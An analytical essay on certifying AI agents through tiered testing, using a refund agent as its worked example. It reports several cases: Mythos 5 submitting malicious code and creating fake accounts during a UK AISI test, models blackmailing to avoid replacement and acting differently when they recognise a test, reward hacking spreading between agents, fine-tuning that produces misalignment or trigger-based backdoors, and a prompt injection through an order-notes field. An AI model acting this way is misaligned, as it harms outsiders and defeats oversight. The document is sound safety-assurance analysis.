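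A larger contest in November, whose results appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives rates per attempt. Participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards with 2.8 per cent of them. The hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 per cent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts at a rate of q would be

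1 − (1 − q)^n

An attacker would then have a 50 per cent chance of breaking the easiest model within six attempts and the hardest within 231. A simple script can send a thousand messages, and that many attempts would break the hardest model 95 per cent of the time.

Real attempts are not independent. Participants sent about 1,260 messages each on average. If each message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants did. Either a minority sent most of the messages or a minority was much more skilled. A bank has to plan for that minority rather than for the average contestant.

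*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that tests with a fixed list of attacks create a false sense of security because real attackers adapt to what they see. It also reports that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, so an attacker does not have to start over with each product.

A certificate could attract attacks. A public register of agents approved to move money would be useful to thieves as well as customers, and a published list of test conditions would show an attacker which conditions the tester had left out.

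### Agents that change their surroundings

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

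The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, which was their standard practice at the time, and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of the other 79 runs.

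In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The testers had planned for a simulated network, but by the end of that run the agent had brought an outsider's project and several fake users into the test conditions.

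A car that drives out of its mapped area also leaves its operational design domain by its own action, but a monitor can check the car's position against the map. In the AISI test, the model had to judge for itself whether the maintainer was part of the exercise, and it judged wrongly.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Long agent runs produce more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack, edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and then let the model continue.

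The attack rate did not fall even with all 16 additions, and Mythos 5 attacked in every observed run. A section telling it not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

When asked directly, Mythos 5 did respond to the evidence, and after about four additions it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would do harm, although for some of them this gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. A certifier who examined Mythos 5 by asking it about the rules, as if it were a candidate for a skipper's licence, might well have passed it.

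The researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. The middle column gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
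| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that it might attack more often where attacking is easier. This is a problem for tiers based on severity, which suit boats because calm water isn't expected to make them capsize. A scheme that ranked an agent's conditions only by how hard they made the work could put some of the most dangerous ones in its lowest tier.

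An agent's surroundings also include other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

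Cheating also carried over to a new task. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. An agent that passes its tests while working alone may therefore need another assessment before it joins a team, even if its permissions stay the same.

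### Models that recognise a test

Software can detect when it is being tested and behave differently, which a hull cannot do during an inclining experiment. In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen's engineers had written code that detected official emissions tests and reduced a diesel car's pollution only during them. A learned system could come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

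In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models in fictional office scenarios where they could avoid replacement through blackmail. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested. The gap is large, but it does not establish that recognising a test made the model blackmail less, because the researchers did not control which runs the model believed were real.

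UK AISI met the same problem with its 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model reliably acts as intended, in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility far more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

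Even a perfect test result can be weak evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 100 test runs. If it recognised none of them as tests, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 per cent. If it recognised 90 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other ten count as evidence, and the limit rises to about 26 per cent. The tester also has to know which ten those were, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal everything it recognised.

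A different kind of suspicion can make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects nobody to suffer. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its attack rate of 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 used the same justification for attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as fake.

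### Changes after the assessment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can change how the model behaves in situations very different from those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

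The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data were for insecure code to use in a computer security class. Two sets of training data with similarly bad code produced very different models. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. The result of fine-tuning also depends on earlier training. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models received identical alignment fine-tuning but ended up with different values, because the researchers had first trained them on documents about different specifications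 of how a model should behave.

New tools and instructions can change how a model behaves without any further training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in tests. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents that act through tools. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies routinely rename an assistant for their own websites, and few would think this affects safety.

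An alteration to a boat can count as a major craft conversion if it means the boat may no longer meet the essential requirements. This test is workable because a surveyor can trace the effects of most alterations. A heavier engine moves the centre of gravity by an amount anyone with the plans can calculate, and it doesn't loosen the hatches. But nobody could have worked out from 6,000 pieces of bad code that training a model on them would make it hostile in conversation. Under the same test, nearly every AI update would count as a major conversion, so a regulator would need a rule that depends on rerunning tests after each change.

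### Whether good behaviour carries over

If training can spread bad behaviour beyond its examples, it might also spread good behaviour. That would help any tier scheme, because a certifier could use tests in some conditions as evidence about behaviour in others.

Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples closely resembling the test, each showing an assistant that declined to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples brought it down to about 1 per cent.

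They got the same improvement from conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This took 3 million tokens of training text instead of about 85 million, even though the AI in these conversations never faced a dilemma itself or used a tool. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated assessment. Training on cases like the test mostly hid the problem, because it raised the test score without improving the results of separate audits.

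Details of the experiments make the success harder to generalise. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's published account of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. A certifier who knew only that a developer had trained its model on ethical advice could not have told the two datasets apart. The experiments also used older models and fictional dilemmas.

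Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026, was more pessimistic, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with the earlier one because he describes what usually happens rather than the best results of a deliberate search.

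The July incident fits Lindsey's account better. Mythos 5 came after the work on advice and presumably had some similar training, yet it often gave the right answer about the maintainer and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check. On present evidence, good behaviour sometimes carries over to new conditions, but a certifier has to test the system in those conditions to find out.

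### What fixed tests can still do

Fixed tests are still useful, and the strongest evidence is how widely their results differ between models. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with results for 20 models on a reward-hacking test. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

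| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance cannot explain a 62-point spread. The design implies at least 125 runs per model, which would give a margin of error of at most about nine points either way if the runs were independent. Runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so the real margin is probably wider, but it is nowhere near 62 points. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is therefore important to a buyer. The three Google models also differ so much that a developer's name is a poor substitute for testing each model.

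The test is less useful for deciding whether 0.8 per cent is low enough for a particular job. That figure comes from ordinary tasks in which nobody was trying to make the agent cheat, and a model that recognised some scenarios as tests might do worse in a real office. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This reduces one source of inflated scores, but a model can still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

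A high cheating rate is easier to interpret than a low one. Recognising a test would normally make a model behave better, so if an agent still cheats in more than half of its runs, a regulator has good reason to keep it away from unsupervised work. A fixed test can therefore support refusing a tier more firmly than granting one.

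## A worked scheme of tiers for AI agents

Suppose an online clothes shop wants an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. The scheme below sorts such agents into four tiers by the conditions they work in. The scheme and its limits are invented for illustration.

The scheme uses four conditions that the shop can observe or enforce: who can send the agent input, how varied its tasks are, whether its actions can be undone, and how soon a person reviews them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, includes similar factors. According to IMDA, an agent is more likely to go wrong if it reads untrusted data, handles complex tasks or works with little human involvement, and its mistakes do more harm if they are hard to reverse.

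### The four tiers

| Condition | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send input | staff, or customers through a form without free text | signed-in customers, typed text only | signed-in customers, including photos and documents | anyone, including by email or through another company's agent |
| Variety of tasks | one kind of request | up to 5 listed kinds | up to 20 listed kinds | any request about an order |
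| Undoing a refund | no money moves until a person approves | the shop can cancel the payment for 48 hours | the refund is shop credit, which the shop can cancel until the customer spends it | the money goes to the customer's card at once |
| Human review | before each refund | every refund, within 24 hours | a random tenth of refunds, within 7 days | a random hundredth, within a month |

An agent belongs to the highest tier in which any of its four conditions falls. The last two rows have to be compatible, because a 48-hour hold is useless if the reviewer takes three days.

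Each tier has its own requirements:

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without a failure | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Attack tests | none | known attacks | two weeks with specialists | two weeks with specialists, then a permanent public contest |
| Who checks | the shop | the shop, using trials that an outside assessor chooses | an outside assessor | an outside assessor, who also audits the logs every month |

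A trial is one complete conversation. It counts as a failure if the agent pays a refund that the shop's policy forbids or reveals another customer's details. Wrongly refused refunds need a separate limit, because otherwise an agent that refused every refund would pass.

A rating in a high tier does not qualify the agent for a lower one. The shop must test it there too, because learned systems can fail at easy tasks even when they succeed at hard ones.

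IMDA describes a similar scheme already in use at Dayos, a business software firm. Dayos scored its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and how feasible human review was. Its agent handles the lowest tier, 60 per cent of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposal, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent. The case study reports cost savings but no error rates. Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier because they are reversible, but an impostor who gets one can do lasting damage before anybody reverses it. Tiers in the refund scheme therefore also depend on who can send the agent input.

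### The label and what voids it

The same model can hold two ratings with different permissions, as a boat can hold two design categories with different maximum loads. For the refund agent, the "load" is the largest refund it may pay. Suppose it passes the tier 2 tests with refunds of up to €500, and the tier 3 tests with refunds of up to €50. Its label might read:

At Tier 2, the agent accepts typed requests and can issue refunds of up to €500, which are held for 48 hours. At Tier 3, it accepts photos and documents and can issue refunds of up to €50 as shop credit. At both tiers, it works only in English and serves only signed-in customers.

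The label describes the conditions in words because a tier number alone would mean little to a buyer. The payment system has to enforce the two limits, because an instruction in the model's prompt is not enough. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to prompts that tell an agent what not to do.

The rating lasts for a year at most. A new model, rewritten instructions, another tool, a different memory setting or a new language voids it immediately. Any change that lets somebody new write text the agent reads also voids it. The agent must then work under tier 1 conditions until the shop has repeated the tests.

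Failures in service can also void the rating. At the tier 3 bound of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 conversations should produce about ten failures. If reviewers find 16 or more, the true rate is probably higher than the bound, because an agent with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would fail that often in less than 5 per cent of samples this size.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

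(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors who read or report that an operation has had no complications. The paper gives the rule for n above 30.

For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1 per cent, which still allows 100 failures in 100,000 conversations. At €50 each, wrong refunds would cost the shop up to €5,000. In tier 2, the bound of 0.3 per cent allows 300 failures, which at €500 each could cost €150,000. Reviewers who catch 97 per cent of them would reduce this to €4,500, but reviewers who catch half would leave €75,000. The larger refund limit in tier 2 is therefore safe only if the human review works, and IMDA warns that people come to trust automated systems too much.

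The test will also fail many agents that meet the standard. An agent that fails on average once in 3,000 conversations, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of passing tier 3 at the first attempt. Developers will be tempted to repeat the test until their agent passes, and an agent that fails in exactly 0.1 per cent of conversations has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The assessor therefore has to record every attempt and use new trials after each change to the agent.

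### Why the trials must come from the conditions of use

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Running 300 scripted conversations ten times each does not give 3,000 independent trials. If the agent always responds the same way to a given script, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

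The mix of conversations in the test also matters. Suppose the agent never fails on simple requests but fails on 1 per cent of disputes about damaged clothes. If one test conversation in 100 is a dispute, a test of 3,000 conversations contains 30 disputes, and the agent has a 74 per cent chance of passing. But if one real conversation in five is a dispute, the agent will fail about 200 times in 100,000 conversations, twice what the bound allows.

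In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that even a claim of one failure in 1,000 is hard to test validly. They want testers to choose trials at random from the system's operational profile, meaning the situations it will meet and how often each occurs. The test environment must match the real one, and the scoring method must be correct. They say the usual AI benchmarks do not meet this standard.

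Scoring is a problem even in well-known tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, but acknowledges that later audits found problems with some of the test's tasks and scoring.

Testing agents with real people as customers is slow. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) allowed people 35 to 40 minutes for four τ-bench shopping tasks. At that pace, 3,000 trials of one task each would take 440 to 500 hours, and 30,000 would take ten times as long. Most testers therefore have a second language model play the customer.

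To check whether that works, Seshadri and colleagues gave retail tasks to an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on 115 tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded with only 39.0 per cent of the American participants on tasks it had completed 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, and with 30.8 per cent on tasks it had never completed in simulation. They had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so chance may explain part of these gaps.

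The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4 per cent with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second group had only 22 participants. A bound for the average customer may therefore not hold for every group, although these failures were not necessarily wrong refunds.

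A simulated customer can also make a test too easy. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one in a telecoms test that volunteered its name at the start of the conversation. An agent that forgot to ask for the customer's name might pass such a test.

A probation period with real customers is a better source of trials. The agent works under the conditions of the tier it is being tested for, but a person approves every refund before the shop pays it. The trials then include the real mix of requests, dialects and bad photographs. Probation must include the busy weeks after Christmas if the rating is to cover them.

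The bound still does not hold against an attacker. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent pay any refund requested, and the phrase occurs in one in a million ordinary conversations. A test of 3,000 trials would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, but a fraudster who knows the phrase can use it every time.

The attack tests therefore have a different pass mark. The payment system must refuse anything over the limits even when an attacker controls the model. If the limits are €50 per refund and €2,000 per day in total, a successful attack can cost the shop at most €2,000 a day. Testers also try to trick the model, since it is useful to know how often this works, but the shop's maximum loss does not depend on the result.

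### When an input source changes unnoticed

Suppose a tier 2 agent reads customers' typed messages and the shop's order records. The records include a notes field that only warehouse staff can write in. The shop then lets outside sellers use its website, and their software can write in the same field. One seller adds a note saying that a customer is entitled to a full refund.

This moves the agent's input from tier 2 to tier 4, although the model, its instructions and its permissions are unchanged. A digital signature on the agent's code would still be valid. A monitor that looks for unusual text might miss the false note because it reads like any other warehouse note.

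The scheme handles this by monitoring permissions instead of text. The certificate lists who can write to each field the agent reads, and a conventional program compares that list with the database's actual permissions every day. When the program finds a new writer, it makes the agent wait for human approval before every refund. The rating lapses as of the day the permissions changed, so the shop also has to review refunds paid since then.

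The shop can draw up the list using what IMDA calls taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. The map can still miss informal routes, such as a warehouse worker pasting a customer's email into the notes. Testers should therefore send a harmless marker phrase through each public channel once a month and search the agent's input for it. If the phrase turns up in a field that only staff should be able to fill, outsiders can reach the agent by a route that the certificate does not list.

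### Three mild conditions and one harsh one

An agent that only refunds parcels that never arrived handles one kind of request, so it belongs to tier 1 for variety. The shop can cancel each refund within 48 hours, and a person reviews it within 24, which puts both conditions in tier 2. But the agent reads emails from anyone, which is a tier 4 condition.

The highest-tier rule looks excessive here, because it requires 30,000 clean trials and a public attack contest even though a person can cancel every wrong refund the next day. But averaging the four conditions would be worse. The average is 2.25, which would put the agent in tier 2, where it would be tested only against known attacks even though any stranger could write to it. Mild conditions elsewhere do not make the emails less dangerous.

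The shop can lower the agent's tier by changing the harsh condition. It could use a conventional program to copy the order number from each email and discard the rest. A stranger could then send the agent only a number, as with a form that has no free-text field. The input would fall into tier 1 and the agent as a whole into tier 2. Customers could no longer explain themselves, but the carrier's tracking record usually matters more for a missing parcel.

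The highest-tier rule discards information. An agent that takes requests only from staff can also reach tier 4, because it pays refunds to cards immediately. Its label would show the same number as the email agent's, although the email agent mainly needs protection from strangers and the refund agent from expensive mistakes. The label should therefore show the tier for each of the four conditions as well as the overall tier.

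### Guarding the model with simpler components

Bloomfield and Rushby would rely much less on trials of the model. If a system has run n times without failing and we know nothing else about it, they put the chance of another n clean runs at about even. An agent with 3,000 clean conversations therefore has roughly an even chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000.

Engineers of conventional critical systems can predict further ahead because they also examine the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if that examination makes them 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, then after n hours of testing without a failure they can predict about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for most learned components, because nobody understands in enough detail how those components work.

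Rare faults add to the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman in which two systems each fail once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1 per cent of those in the second. Fixing each fault as it appears would therefore make the first system much safer but hardly change the second.

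Their alternative is to treat the learned component as untrusted and have a simpler, well-understood component check what it does. In one of their examples, an AI system flies a drone inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave that airspace.

The refund agent's guard would be a short program between the model and the payment system. It would pay only if all of these hold:

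- the order exists and belongs to the signed-in customer;
- the shop has not already refunded it;
- the refund is no more than the customer paid, and no more than the limit for the tier;
- the money goes back to the original card, or becomes credit on the same account;
- the day's total stays below €2,000.

Programmers can test each rule separately and read every line of the code. If a check fails, the guard holds the refund and passes the case to a person. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping AI out of such guards, because engineers need more confidence in the guard than in the component it checks, and AI could make the guard's behaviour impossible to verify.

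This rating applies to the whole system: the model, the guard, the payment limits and the people who review refunds. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) likewise urge regulators to focus on the deployed system and its use, not only on the AI model. A shop could then replace the model without rechecking the limit on its losses, but it would still need new trials to learn how often the agent makes mistakes within that limit.

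However, a simple guard can check only what a simple program can detect. The refund guard can look up what a customer paid for a pair of shoes, but it cannot determine whether the shoes arrived torn. That requires interpreting a photograph, which usually takes another learned model. The guard also cannot reliably detect whether a reply reveals something private about another customer. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this limit and expect that checks on systems built around language models will probably involve more AI.

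The same problem arises in self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same faulty classifications and predictions to check the car's planned movements could easily approve a fatal movement.

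A second learned model can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the agent and a photo checker each wrongly accept one false damage claim in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. If the checker also accepted a tenth of the false claims that the agent accepts, both would accept one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that such errors are independent. A fraudster will also look for photographs that both models accept.

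They suggest using several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with a simple detector to choose between them. In the shop, the customer could choose the type of request from a menu. For a missing parcel, the guard would check the carrier's tracking record without AI. A customer who falsely chose "missing parcel" to avoid sending a photograph would fail that check if the carrier had recorded a delivery. The shop could then let the agent refund missing parcels immediately, but have a person approve every refund for damaged clothes.
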